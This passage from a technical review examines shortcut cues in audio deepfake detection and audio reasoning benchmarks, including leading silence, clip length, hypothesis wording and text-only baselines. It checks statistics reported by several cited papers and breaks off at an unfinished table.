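Elabid and Arar also tested their classifiers on In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and fake recordings of public figures. The silence cue is reversed in this dataset, with a median leading silence of 0.00 seconds for bona fide clips and 0.24 seconds for spoofed ones. Trimming both the training and the test audio, which had worsened the results on ASVspoof 2019, lowered the EER on In-the-Wild at most layers, and the improvement was statistically clear in 11 of the 24 configurations.

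### The cost of training without the silence cue

Rubio and colleagues tried to train detectors not to rely on silence. Their detectors combined XLS-R, a large pretrained speech model, with a network that classified its output. One training method used only artificial distortion, while the other randomly applied silence trimming, echo, background noise, simulated telephone codecs and other changes. They used each method on ASVspoof 2019 alone and on ASVspoof 2019 combined with ASVspoof 5.

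They then compared the detectors in their test with four seconds of added zeros, using the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation clips. Their measure was detection cost, a weighted combination of misses and false alarms at a fixed threshold, where 0 is perfect. They report the effects as relative changes, which look dramatic when the original cost is tiny. Converting them to absolute costs gives approximately these results:

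| Training | Unaltered clips | Zeros before spoofed speech | Zeros after spoofed speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion, 2019 data | 0.004 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Distortion, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 data | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Trimming and other changes, 2019 data | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Trimming and other changes, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 data | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The first detector depended heavily on silence. Also padding the bona fide clips barely changed its detection cost, so nearly all the new errors were spoofed clips that it accepted as bona fide. A detector that has learned to associate silence with human speech would be expected to make this kind of error. However, the padding was unusually long, and the detectors receive only about four seconds of audio, so zeros at the start could push speech out of that window. The last column is cleaner evidence because zeros at the end cannot do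 this.

Rubio and colleagues conclude that training with trimming removes the dependence but considerably reduces accuracy. On the 2019 data, the detector trained with trimming was less sensitive to the zeros but did worse than the distortion-trained detector even on the padded clips. The method also changed many things besides silence, so the experiment cannot show how much of the extra loss in accuracy came from trimming.

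The protection was also incomplete. When the researchers added four seconds of noise before both spoofed and bona fide clips, the cost of the last detector in the table rose from 0.26 to about 0.91.

They also conclude that adding ASVspoof 5 training data, which has the same bias, does not solve the problem. The second detector, trained with this extra data, still got worse when they added zeros, but much less than the first.

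### Leading silence in audiovisual deepfakes

Silence can also reveal whether a video is fake. FakeAVCeleb, a widely used collection of about 21,000 real and manipulated videos, contains fake speech from a single voice-cloning system, SV2TTS. According to *DeepFake Doctor* (2025), Boldisor and colleagues found that videos with both fake images and fake sound begin with several milliseconds of silence that real videos lack. In ASVspoof 2019, by contrast, the bona fide clips have more silence.

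*DeepFake Doctor* extends the check to each type of manipulation, counting only silences of at least 20 milliseconds. The leading silence appeared in every type that included fake audio, which suggests it came from generating the speech or processing the output. Supervised detectors, which train on labeled real and fake videos, learned to use the silence, but self-supervised detectors trained only on real videos did not, because their training data contained no fake speech to associate with it.

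Cutting such a short silence from only the soundtrack would put the sound out of sync with the picture. A detector that compares lip movements with speech might then use the misalignment as a new cue. Cutting the same interval from the sound and the picture, in both real and fake videos, avoids this.

Trimming the silence would not remove every difference between the files. *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data* (2026) reports a strong association between file size, video duration and the real or fake label in the 1M-Deepfakes Detection Challenge dataset, and similar relationships in FakeAVCeleb. File size depends on both duration and how the picture and sound were compressed, and the compression differences would remain after trimming.

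## Clip length and hypothesis wording in audio entailment

In an audio entailment test, a model must decide whether a premise supports a hypothesis. The premise is a recording, and the hypothesis is either part of that recording or a separate written sentence. Either way, the hypothesis adds surface cues, because people and language models tend to word true, uncertain and false statements differently. When the hypothesis is part of the recording, its wording also affects the clip's length.

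### A spoken example

*SoundMind* (Diao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Audio Logical Reasoning (ALR) dataset, which turns written logic problems from LogiQA 2.0 NLI into speech. Each problem has two premises and a conclusion, which serves as the hypothesis. In one item, the first premise is that too little exposure to bacteria in childhood is a main reason for the rise in diabetes among children under five, and that rural children have fewer allergies because they are exposed to bacteria earlier. The second is that most bacteria on human skin are protective. The conclusion is that an environment that destroys bacteria too thoroughly may harm children's health, and the correct answer is "entailed".

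A synthetic voice reads out the premises, the conclusion and the instructions, and the model has to answer "entailed" or "not-entailed". The instructions define "not-entailed" as meaning that the conclusion can't be true given the premises, which is the definition of a contradiction. A conclusion that may or may not be true is also not entailed, but neither answer is correct for it under the instructions as written.

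The researchers put each problem into conversational language and had a speech synthesiser, MegaTTS 3, read it aloud. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, then wrote step-by-step reasoning that ends with the answer, and the synthesiser read that aloud too. Each of the 6,446 items therefore has two recordings, a question and a response.

| Split | Entailed | Not entailed | Average question | Average response |
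|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2,326 | 2,858 | 62 s | 608 s |
| Test | 296 | 360 | 58 s | 587 s |
| Validation | 264 | 342 | 58 s | 586 s |

### What the ALR duration histograms measure

Diao and colleagues plotted a histogram of durations for each label in each split, which is how an audit of clip length should begin. They report that most recordings last 3 to 12 minutes and that 28.6% of the training recordings last 9 to 12 minutes. The histograms appear to describe the responses, since the questions last only about a minute. The reported dataset size of 1,074 hours also fits the responses alone, which total about 1,082 hours by the averages above; including the questions would add another 110 hours.

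A model taking the test receives the question and has to produce the response itself, so it can't use the length of the reference response as a shortcut. Even if it received the reference response, it wouldn't need the length, because the recording ends with the answer. If response length differs between the labels, the difference shows something about how DeepSeek-R1 reasons.

Response length does play a part in training. The researchers fine-tuned a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. For written responses, a correct answer earned 2 points, and length earned up to 1 point:

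length reward = min(1, length of the model's response / length of the reference response)

The reward does not penalize reasoning for exceeding the reference length, so it encourages long reasoning whichever answer is correct and provides no information about an item's label.

A length shortcut in ALR would have to come from the questions, but the paper has no histogram of question length by label. About 58 words of each question are instructions that hardly vary, so the questions differ in length mainly because of their premises and conclusions.

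### Checking the claims about labels and duration

Giving every split the same proportion of each duration bin leaves any link between duration and label in place, so Diao and colleagues are wrong that it "helps prevent duration-based bias". They describe such a link themselves when they report that the surplus of not-entailed items is especially large between 240 and 420 seconds, where "audio complexity appears to challenge entailment determination". But the complexity of the audio cannot have influenced the answers, because they were fixed in the text before the synthesiser produced any audio.

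They also state that label proportions are consistent across splits. The counts in their table support this, but the percentages in their text do not.

| Split | Entailed, from the counts | Entailed, according to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 44.9% | 42.8% |
| Test | 45.1% | 54.9% |
| Validation | 43.6% | 56.3% |

The text's figure for the test set is exactly the share of items that are *not* entailed, and its figure for the validation set is within 0.1 points of the corresponding share. The text also gives 360 entailed and 296 not-entailed test items, the reverse of the table. The researchers probably swapped the labels in both places, though a swap does not explain the 42.8%. These discrepancies are in the paper's first version. In the abstract of the November 2025 version, Diao and colleagues call the dataset SoundMind, still give 6,446 items, and mention no correction. Anyone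 using the dataset should count the labels in the files.

The most specific claim is that 56.9% of training recordings lasting 480 to 540 seconds are entailed, compared with 44.9% overall. The researchers suggest "unique acoustic features or annotation artifacts" as possible causes. Acoustic features are an unlikely cause, since the same synthesiser produced all the speech. Chance is another possibility, but it depends on the number of clips in the bin, which the researchers do not report. With 200 clips, the bin's share would be 3.4 standard errors from the overall share. With 50 clips, it would be only 1.7 standard errors away, which is unremarkable for the most unusual of a dozen or more bins.

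The bin probably holds at least 200 clips. The neighbouring range, from 540 to 720 seconds, contains about 1,480 training clips, or almost 500 per minute of duration, and this bin is unlikely to be much emptier. If the 56.9% is correct, the difference is therefore probably not due to chance. If the labels were swapped here too, 43.1% of the bin is entailed, which is close to the overall share, but then it is unclear why the researchers singled this bin out.

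Even a real reversal would be a weak cue. A program that answered "entailed" for response lengths in this bin and "not-entailed" for all others would be right on 55.7% of the training set if the bin held 200 clips, and on 56.4% if it held 490. Always answering "not-entailed" would be right on 55.1%.

### Model scores on ALR

Diao and colleagues did not test a duration-only classifier, so the best available reference point is the majority baseline, which is 54.9% on the test set regardless of which label is more common.

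| Model | Accuracy on spoken questions |
|---|---|
| Always the more common label | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 58.2% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 70.6% |
| MiniCPM-o | 73.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, fine-tuned on ALR | 81.4% |

The majority baseline has a standard error of 1.9 points on the 656 test items, so Qwen2-Audio is barely distinguishable from a program that always gives the same answer. The other models score at least 15 points above the baseline. They are general-purpose models, and unless they had trained on ALR, they could not have learned which clip lengths go with which label in it.

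The fine-tuned model did have that opportunity, and it answered 534 test questions correctly, 25 more than before fine-tuning. Diao and colleagues also gave both versions of the model the questions as text, and accuracy rose from 80.8% to 83.8% with fine-tuning. Written questions have no duration, so the fine-tuned model can improve without any cue from the audio. But they still have a word count and characteristic wording, and either could contribute to the gain.

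### Hypothesis-only baselines in written entailment

Research on written entailment shows how much a hypothesis's wording alone can reveal. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses without their premises. They tested it on SNLI, whose premises are image captions, and on MultiNLI, which has the same three labels but covers more kinds of text. The classifier used single words and pairs of neighbouring words, plus four-character sequences for MultiNLI.

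| Test set | Always the most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% |

Gururangan and colleagues note that Poliak and colleagues, working at the same time, found similar biases in multiple entailment datasets. *HypoNLI* (2020) takes the term "hypothesis-only bias" from Poliak and colleagues and traces the bias to how people wrote the hypotheses.

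For both datasets, paid workers received a premise and had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Writing thousands of sentences this way encourages habits. To find them, Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ *p*(word, label) / (*p*(word) × *p*(label)) ]

PMI is zero if a word is equally common under every label and positive if it is more common under the label in question. The researchers added 100 to the raw counts to keep very rare words from dominating the ranking.

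Entailed hypotheses tended to replace specific words with general ones, such as "animal" for "dog", and exact numbers with "some" or "at least". Neutral hypotheses added details missing from the premise, often a purpose or a cause. Contradictions used words like "nobody" and "no", or described an activity incompatible with most others, such as sleeping. Each word is uncommon, and even "sleeping", one of the strongest signs of contradiction in SNLI, appears in only 3.2% of contradictions. The classifier succeeded by combining many such cues, so deleting a few of these words would not have made it fail.

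The instructions to the workers may have started some of these habits. The example premise was "Two dogs are running through a field." The entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors", the neutral one described puppies running "to catch a stick", and the contradiction described the pets sitting on a couch. "Animal" and "outdoors" both became strong signs of entailment in the dataset.

Hypothesis length also differed by label. In SNLI, 60% of entailed hypotheses had seven words or fewer, while the median neutral hypothesis had nine. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailed, compared with a third for each label overall. Workers may have written many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word appeared in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.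 Length was a weaker cue in MultiNLI.

In ALR, a difference like this would slightly affect clip duration, because the synthetic voice reads the conclusion aloud. The voice reads about 2.9 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, so two extra words would add roughly a second to a one-minute recording. Differences in premise length would probably keep a duration-only classifier from detecting this. A classifier given only the text of each conclusion would be a more sensitive test, but Diao and colleagues do not report one.

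### Hard examples and other ways of writing hypotheses

Gururangan and colleagues then tested three models that read both sentences. They divided each test set into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. The best model, DIIN, was right on 93.4% of the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% of the hard ones. On MultiNLI examples from the same genres as the training data, it was right on 87.6% of the easy examples and 64.1% of the hard ones.

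The researchers concluded that the models relied heavily on cues in the hypothesis. The gap is consistent with this conclusion but does not prove it, because unusual wording may also make an example harder for a model that uses the premise properly. Srikanth and Rudinger's test with rewritten premises showed that a model can use the premise even where the hypothesis-only baseline is strong.

Gururangan and colleagues explain that discarding the easy examples is not a reliable remedy. If a designer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses and becomes a cue for those labels. The easy examples also contain real inferences, such as that a dog is an animal. Balancing the cues across the labels may therefore work better than removing them.

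Surface cues also depend on how the hypotheses are produced. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) describes hypotheses made from the correct and incorrect answers to existing questions about films, so nobody wrote a sentence to fit an entailment label. Hypothesis length had little or no correlation with the label, and negation words no longer marked the hypotheses that were not entailed.

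However, a model may not use the premise even when the hypothesis-only baseline is weak. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) presents a later collection, designed to be difficult for models, on which hypothesis-only models do poorly. In the second of its three rounds, a model trained on the collection scored 43.3% with the premise and 42.6% without it, so the premise contributed almost nothing. The gap between a model's score and the hypothesis-only baseline is more informative than either score alone.

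### Why clip length cannot predict the label in AudioCaps and Clotho entailment

In *Audio Entailment*, Deshmukh, Han and colleagues (2024) built two datasets from recordings of everyday sounds in AudioCaps and Clotho, collections in which people had described each sound in words. The hypotheses are written sentences. For a recording of someone quickly turning the pages of a book, the entailed hypothesis is that a person is moving the pages of a book or paper. The neutral hypothesis is that a person is organising documents and occasionally flipping through pages, and the contradictory one is that a person is typing on a keyboard.

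Every clip has a hypothesis for each of the three labels. GPT-4 received five human descriptions of a recording and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Human annotators then checked the sentences. When they rejected one, they listened to the recording and wrote a replacement.

This design prevents clip duration from predicting the label by itself. A classifier given only the duration receives the same input for all three hypotheses of a clip, so it gives the same answer each time. Exactly one of those answers is correct, which makes its accuracy one third. The same holds for background noise, file compression and every other property of the recording. A model could still use duration together with the wording if, for instance, the typical length of a neutral hypothesis depended on the length of the clip.

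The equal proportions also expose models that accept every hypothesis. With one prompt, the audio language model LTU-AS accepted every entailed hypothesis in the Clotho test set and almost every neutral and contradictory one, which gave it an accuracy of 33.4%.

### Wording cues in AudioCaps and Clotho entailment

With clip length ruled out, the wording of the hypotheses is the main remaining risk. Deshmukh and colleagues report these statistics:

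| Dataset | Hours of audio | Median hypothesis length | Longest hypothesis | Different words used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clotho, training | 23.98 | 68 characters | 195 characters | 4,678 |
| Clotho, validation | 6.56 | 69 characters | 208 characters | 2,828 |
| Clotho, test | 6.50 | 67 characters | 192 characters | 2,759 |
| AudioCaps, test | 2.63 | 57 characters | 207 characters | 3,901 |

(The preprint gives these lengths in words, but the published version's "characters" must be right, since the example hypotheses have between 6 and 18 words.)

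The statistics combine all three labels, so they cannot show whether length predicts the label. The paper gives six example sets of three hypotheses, three sets from the finished datasets and three illustrating GPT-4's output. The neutral hypotheses in these sets average 13.0 words, the entailed ones 11.3 and the contradictions 9.3. Eighteen hand-picked sentences are far too few to establish a pattern, but the differences are large enough to justify counting the words in the full datasets.

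Deshmukh and colleagues instructed GPT-4 not to use negation, including words like "no" and "without", and tried to avoid neutral and contradictory hypotheses that were too easy. Two of the six example contradictions still contain "no", while none of the other twelve sentences do. The instructions also reused the two-dogs example from SNLI, with the same three hypotheses. If that example encouraged human writers to put "animals" and "outdoors" in entailed sentences, it may have had the same effect on GPT-4.

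Using a language model to write the hypotheses does not generally avoid the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also achieve high accuracy on text entailment data generated by three language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on the other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that language models share distinctive patterns in their writing. Human checking of the kind Deshmukh and colleagues used does little about this, because an annotator who looks at one sentence at a time can see that it is false for the recording, but not that false sentences tend to be shorter.

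The paper reports no test without audio, but its results offer a clue about the wording. MS CLAP 2023, a model that turns sounds and sentences into vectors that can be compared, had an accuracy of 51.6% on the Clotho test set without training on the task. The researchers measured the similarity between the recording's and hypothesis's vectors and used thresholds to convert it into a label. When they instead trained a linear classifier on the two vectors joined end to end, accuracy rose to 83.3%. They interpret the result as evidence that the vectors support primitive reasoning.

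A linear classifier, however, is poorly suited to checking whether a hypothesis matches a recording. It calculates one number from the recording and another from the hypothesis, and adds them. Take a recording of barking and a recording of rain, with the hypotheses "a dog is barking" and "rain is falling". Let *A* be the number for the recording and *H* the number for the hypothesis, with a positive sum favouring entailment over contradiction. To label all four combinations correctly, the classifier needs

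*A*(barking) + *H*(dog) > 0 and *A*(rain) + *H*(rain) > 0

*A*(barking) + *H*(rain) < 0 and *A*(rain) + *H*(dog) < 0

The two sums in the first line add up to a positive total, and the two in the second line to a negative one. But both totals consist of the same four numbers, so no linear classifier can get all four combinations right.

The classifier can learn which wordings go with which label, and it can adjust for the type of recording. An accuracy of 83.3% therefore suggests that the wording reveals the label of many hypotheses. This inference would fail if the classifier had an additional nonlinear layer, but the paper describes it as linear. Training the same classifier on the hypothesis vectors alone would settle the question. If its accuracy stayed near 83%, the recordings would have contributed almost nothing.

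## Questions that can be answered without the audio

In audio entailment, the wording of a hypothesis can reveal its label. A multiple-choice question gives a model even more text to use, because the wrong options appear beside the right one. Researchers measure how well questions can be answered from the text alone by running a text-only baseline, a model that receives the question and options but no audio.

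### How the text gives the answer away

MMAU is a widely used benchmark of questions about short clips of speech, sound and music. One of its questions asks for the source of the "moo" sound in a recording. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the word "moo" already identifies the animal.

The answer options can also help a model answer without the audio. In *Are you really listening?*, Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) gave text-only models the questions from MuChoMusic, a music benchmark. One question is about which instrument starts the piece, and the options are a synthesizer, a "rueful tune", an acoustic guitar and vocals. Llama 3.1 70B ruled out the rueful tune because it is not an instrument, then correctly chose the acoustic guitar, which often opens folk, rock and pop songs. MuChoMusic deliberately includes wrong options that are true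 of the recording but do not answer the question. These help researchers analyse errors but are easy to eliminate.

Even when experts write the questions carefully, a model can answer some of them without the audio. For *HumMusQA* (Weck, Puentes and colleagues, 2026), three music theorists wrote 320 questions, answered each other's questions blind and revised any with implausible options. Gemini 2.5 Flash still answered 42.7% of them correctly from the text alone, compared with 25% expected by chance. One question asks for the name of "a very popular type of synthesizer sound" and offers supersaw, square, triangle and sine. The last three are basic waveforms, so "very popular" points to the supersaw.

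### Running a text-only baseline

The simplest way to test whether a question needs the audio is to leave the audio out. Some models then refuse to answer, and counting refusals as errors makes the benchmark look more dependent on audio than it is. Zang and colleagues had this problem with MuChoMusic's standard prompt, so they told the models to guess even if they had not heard anything.

Replacing the audio with silence or noise keeps the input in the format that an audio model expects. But silence is still an input, and Foo and colleagues cite evidence that it can change a model's answers, which is why they omitted the audio instead. Weck and colleagues tried several versions:

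| Model | Real audio | Noise | Silence | No audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.3% | 46.2% | 47.0% | not reported |
| Music Flamingo | 58.5% | 42.9% | 42.2% | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.9% | 37.8% | 39.8% | 42.7% |

Gemini scored five points lower when the audio was replaced with noise than when it was left out. A designer who can run only one version should probably leave the audio out, since the aim is to measure how well a model can answer from the text alone.

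A model that favours the first option will beat chance, even without the audio, if the right answer is often first. Shuffling the options and averaging over several orders removes this advantage. Shuffling also shows whether a model's answers depend on the order. Over four random orders, Qwen2.5-Omni chose the same answer every time for 66.6% of the HumMusQA questions, but Gemini did so for only 35.0%. Gemini was more consistent without the audio, at 48.8%.

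Another useful baseline is the text model that the audio model is built on. OpenMU, a music model built on Llama 3 8B, scored lower on MuChoMusic with the audio than Llama 3 8B did without it.

### The share of the score that remains without audio

Foo and colleagues summarise the baseline as a ratio:

retained share = accuracy without audio / accuracy with audio

One study tested eight audio language models on MMAU, on MMAR, which emphasises reasoning, and on the multiple-choice part of the larger MMAU-Pro. On average, the models kept 60% to 72% of their scores without audio.

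This ratio exaggerates the problem, because guessing also earns points. Suppose a model scores 50% with audio and 25% without it on four-option questions. Its retained share is 50%, although the text has told it nothing. Subtracting chance from both scores corrects this:

corrected share = (accuracy without audio − chance) / (accuracy with audio − chance)

Foo and colleagues do not make this correction, but their averages are enough to calculate it.

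| Benchmark | With audio | Without audio | Original text model | Chance | Retained share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 37.4% | 25.0% | 65% | 45% |
| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 30.4% | 25.0% | 61% | 29% |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0% | 36.0% | 29.5% | 25.9% | 72% | 42% |

Correcting for chance changes the ranking. MMAU-Pro has the highest uncorrected retained share mainly because its scores with audio are low, so chance makes up more of them. The difference can be large for single models. DeSTA-2.5 scored 28.1% on MMAU without audio, which is 43% of its score with audio but only 8% after the correction.

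Even after correction, the text accounts for a large part of what these benchmarks measure. Without audio, the audio models also scored higher than the text models they were built from. Audio Flamingo 3, for instance, scored 60.9% on MMAU without audio, while its original text model scored 45.5%. Foo and colleagues conclude that training on audio tasks makes models rely more on text. The models may have learned which answers are typical for such questions, but they may also just have become better at answering in the required format.

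The averages don't show how much the benefit of audio varies between kinds of question. On the 1,047 MMAU-Pro questions about sounds, accuracy was 44.5% with audio and 41.6% without it, a difference of only 2.9 points. On MMAU's speech questions, audio added 27.7 points.

As with other partial-input tests, a model that can guess an answer from the text may still use the recording when it has one.

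### How much of the clip a question needs

Foo and colleagues also cut each clip into two, three, four or five equal parts and gave the models one part at a time. They counted a question as needing audio if a model answered it correctly with the whole clip and incorrectly without audio. Depending on the benchmark, 22% to 30% of the questions needed audio. If the model was also wrong on every part, they counted the question as needing the whole clip. Only 3.0% to 4.2% of the questions that needed audio needed the whole clip, which is roughly 1% of all questions.

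That figure is probably too low, because one lucky answer is enough to disqualify a question. A model guessing at random among four options would be right on at least one of two parts 44% of the time, and on at least one of five parts 76% of the time. The effect should be smaller for real models, which do not guess independently on each part. However, the researchers do not correct for it or state which division the figure uses.

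The average scores on half clips avoid this problem. If the evidence for every question were in just one half, the models should do as well on that half as on the whole clip, and as badly on the other half as without audio. Their average would then be midway between their scores with the whole clip and without audio.

| Questions | Whole clip | Half clip, average | No audio | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
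| MMAU speech | 67.2% | 57.5% | 39.5% | 53.4% |
| MMAR speech | 61.9% | 52.7% | 34.9% | 48.4% |
| MMAU sound | 72.8% | 68.3% | 47.2% | 60.0% |
| MMAU music | 65.9% | 64.6% | 47.1% | 56.5% |

Every average is above the midpoint, so many questions can be answered from either half. For music, scores with half a clip were almost as high as with the whole clip, as expected if the questions are about genre or an instrument that plays throughout. If most questions had required both halves, the averages would have been close to the scores without audio. So the main conclusion holds even if the true share of questions that need the whole clip is several times the reported share.

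In a benchmark advertised for its long clips, a recording's length is a poor measure of how much listening a question requires. A question about one sentence in an hour-long interview tests whether a model can find the sentence and understand it. Finding it can be hard, but it is a different skill from connecting remarks made 40 minutes apart. Designers can distinguish these skills by reporting both the length of the passage that contains the evidence and the model's scores on parts of the clip.

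Foo and colleagues' results come from fairly short clips. Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026) report in *LongAudioSpan* that clips average about 10 seconds in MMAU, 20 seconds in MMAR and two minutes in MMAU-Pro. Their own benchmark uses 360 recordings of 10 minutes to 2.7 hours. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, answered 79.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly for recordings under 30 minutes and 70.3% for those over an hour. They attribute the difficulty mainly to finding a few relevant facts in a long recording. *ReListen* (2026) starts from the same idea and tests a method that searches a long recording for the evidence, then answers from the selected audio.

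Some models never receive the whole recording. Voxtral-Small received only the first 40 minutes of the longest recordings and scored 31.9% on them. GPT-5.4 scored 40.6% on the same questions when given only the text of the questions and options. Six of the seven open-source models did worse than this text-only baseline on recordings of over an hour. Their scores alone are therefore no evidence that they benefited from the audio, though the comparison doesn't rule it out, because GPT-5.4 is a stronger language model than they are.

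### Filters against text-only answers

Zang and colleagues kept MuChoMusic's recordings, questions and correct answers and replaced the wrong options. The best of their 11 text-only models had reached 56.4% on the original, and eight had scored above 50%. To measure how well the wrong options tempt a text model, the researchers defined a perceptual index:

PI = probability the text model gives to the wrong options / probability it gives to all options

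If a text model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the three wrong ones a combined 40%, PI is 0.4. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3 write many plausible wrong answers for each question. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, then compared them in groups, and the researchers kept the four it rated most likely. Each question appears four times in the test, each time with a different one of the four left out.

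The average PI rose from 0.427 to 0.861, and the accuracy of the text-only models fell to about chance. Audio models that received noise instead of music also fell to chance or below. PI predicted the accuracy of all 11 text models well (correlation of −0.74 across questions), even though a single model had selected the options. Different text models evidently use many of the same cues, so filtering with one model can also help prevent others from answering without the audio.

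But the new options may have introduced another cue. A text model with no preference among four options would give a PI of 0.75. The PI here is 0.861, so the wrong answers look more plausible to the text model than the right one. A model trained on questions made this way could learn to pick the option that seems least likely.

In *Audio-centric Video Understanding Benchmark without Text Shortcut*, Yang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) present AVUT, a benchmark of questions about the sound in videos. They permute the answer options to filter out questions that can be answered from the text alone. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time in one order, but only 0.4% of the time in four orders in a row, so if a model is right every time, the text probably contains a cue.

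Models can also use video to answer questions without listening. An earlier version of the work, *ACVUBench* (2025), tested GPT-4o on the videos without sound. It still correctly answered 60.4% of the human-written questions about what people said, compared with 90.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro with sound. GPT-4o may have got some of these answers from subtitles or from the questions themselves. It scored only 33% to 35% on counting sounds and finding when they occurred.

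The most elaborate filter comes from DCASE, an annual challenge in sound recognition. The organisers of DCASE's *Audio-Dependent Question Answering* (2026) took a few questions from existing benchmarks, including MMAU and MMAR, and had people write the rest. Every question then went through four steps:

1. The organisers removed questions that audio language models could answer without audio.
2. They used a language model to check that outside knowledge was not enough to answer the question.
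3. They removed questions with statistical cues in the text, using perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model.
4. People checked the remaining questions and answers.

Entrants could use only open-source audio models, with at most 30 billion parameters each and 100 billion in total, and could not label the evaluation set by hand. The organisers ranked systems by accuracy, and also planned to shuffle the answer options and measure how much each system's score varied.

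According to the DCASE (2026) results, 14 teams submitted 36 systems, and the winner, from Chung-Ang University, had an accuracy of 58.33%. The organisers' strongest baseline, an unmodified Qwen3-Omni, reached 53.17%, and only five teams beat it. Every system with scores on both sets scored lower on the evaluation set than on the development set, by 6.6 to 26.0 points. Qwen3-Omni lost 9.3 points, which suggests the evaluation questions were harder in general. The system with the best development score, 73.43%, lost 25.5 points and finished behind the baseline, so its team had probably fitted it too closely to the development questions.

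The rankings include neither the shuffling results nor a score without audio. Chance on the development set was 25.46%, but systems might still score higher than that from the text alone, despite the filter. Running the best systems again without the recordings would show how much of the 58.33% depended on the audio.

### Whether a filter removes the cue

Filtering can make a benchmark look better than it is. If a designer deletes every question that a text model answers correctly, and the model always gives the same answer to the same question, it will score 0% on the rest, even if they contain many cues that it failed to use correctly. The baseline on a filtered benchmark therefore has to come from a text model that wasn't used for the filtering.

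Huang and colleagues checked whether candidate multiple-choice questions for the main set of LongAudioSpan could be answered without the audio. A language model tried each question three times from the question and options alone, and they discarded the question if the model was right more than once. They then repeated the test with a transcript of the speech and discarded questions that the model answered correctly all three times. The first check rejected 37% of the questions that reached it, and the second rejected 41%. About 8% of the candidates passed all the automatic checks.

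GPT-5.4 still answered 40.9% of the surviving questions correctly without audio or transcript. The best audio model scored 74.6%, so the question text alone gave GPT-5.4 about a third of that model's margin over chance. With the transcript, GPT-5.4 scored 59.7%.

Two things could explain the 40.9%. GPT-5.4 may have used cues that the filtering model missed, as BERT did with SWAG. Huang and colleagues don't identify the filtering model, but it may have been Qwen3.7-Plus, which they used to generate the questions. The filter was also lenient, since a question that the filtering model could answer from the text half the time had a 50% chance of passing.

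The text-only score was nearly the same for the three duration groups (41.1%, 41.1% and 40.6%), so questions about long recordings were no easier or harder to guess than the others. The lower scores of audio models on long recordings must have another cause.

Huang and colleagues also tried to keep the question generator from producing these cues. Whenever a question failed the text-only checks, a language model described the flaw, such as an absurd wrong option or a right answer that repeats the question's wording, and the generator received this description as advice. The share of questions passing the text-only and solvability checks rose from about 8% to 12% over the construction run, so the advice helped.

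Another set of questions in the benchmark relies on edits to the recordings. The researchers inserted a sound, masked a passage, or changed its volume or speed. The first question asks how often the edit occurs and where. The second asks what the speakers were discussing at that point, and the third how it relates to the rest of the recording. A model earns credit only up to its first mistake, so guessing gives an average score of

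(1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64) / 3 = 10.9%

Without audio, GPT-5.4 scored 10.4%, or 12.6% when given the transcript. The best audio model scored 29.0%. World knowledge doesn't help a model locate an edit that the researchers made themselves, so this design removes the cue more thoroughly than filtering did, but it requires every question to follow the same pattern.

Another remedy is to leave out the answer options. For one recording, all five closed-source models correctly chose 08:12 from four possible start times for a customer's testimonial. When they had to give the time without options, none got it right. Even a model that uses the audio can apparently use the options to confirm an answer it could not produce.

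*AUDITA* (Kabir, Kurdydyk and colleagues, 2026) contains trivia questions intended to require both the text and long stretches of audio. People answered 32.13% correctly on average, and audio models less than 8.86%, so the models could answer few of the questions from text cues. But trivia also tests knowledge, so a model may have processed a recording correctly and still lacked the knowledge to answer.

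### When the spoken words give the answer away

Leaving out the audio also removes the spoken words, which can themselves be a cue. If a benchmark asks how a speaker feels, a model could do well by transcribing the speech and ignoring the voice, because sad speakers often say sad things. A second baseline, which receives the question and a transcript, measures how well a model can do from the words alone. Using the words is legitimate if the question is about what someone said, but not if it is about their tone of voice.

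*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) introduced LISTEN, a benchmark that contrasts the emotion in the words with the emotion in the voice. It compares each model's answers from the text, from the audio and from both. In one comparison, Baichuan-Omni barely distinguished the emotions from the audio alone, giving the same answer for 69% of angry clips, 91% of calm ones and 81% of disgusted ones.

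Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DEAF*, extended the idea to background sounds and speakers. Their 2,756 clips include happy words in a sad voice, talk of a kitchen over traffic noise, and a young voice speaking as a grandmother. They tested seven models under three conditions. In the first, the words conflicted with the sound. In the second, the words and sound agreed, but the written prompt described the sound wrongly. The third had both problems. The table gives the range of accuracy across the models, counting an answer as correct if it matches the sound.

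| Question about | Conflicting words | Misleading prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
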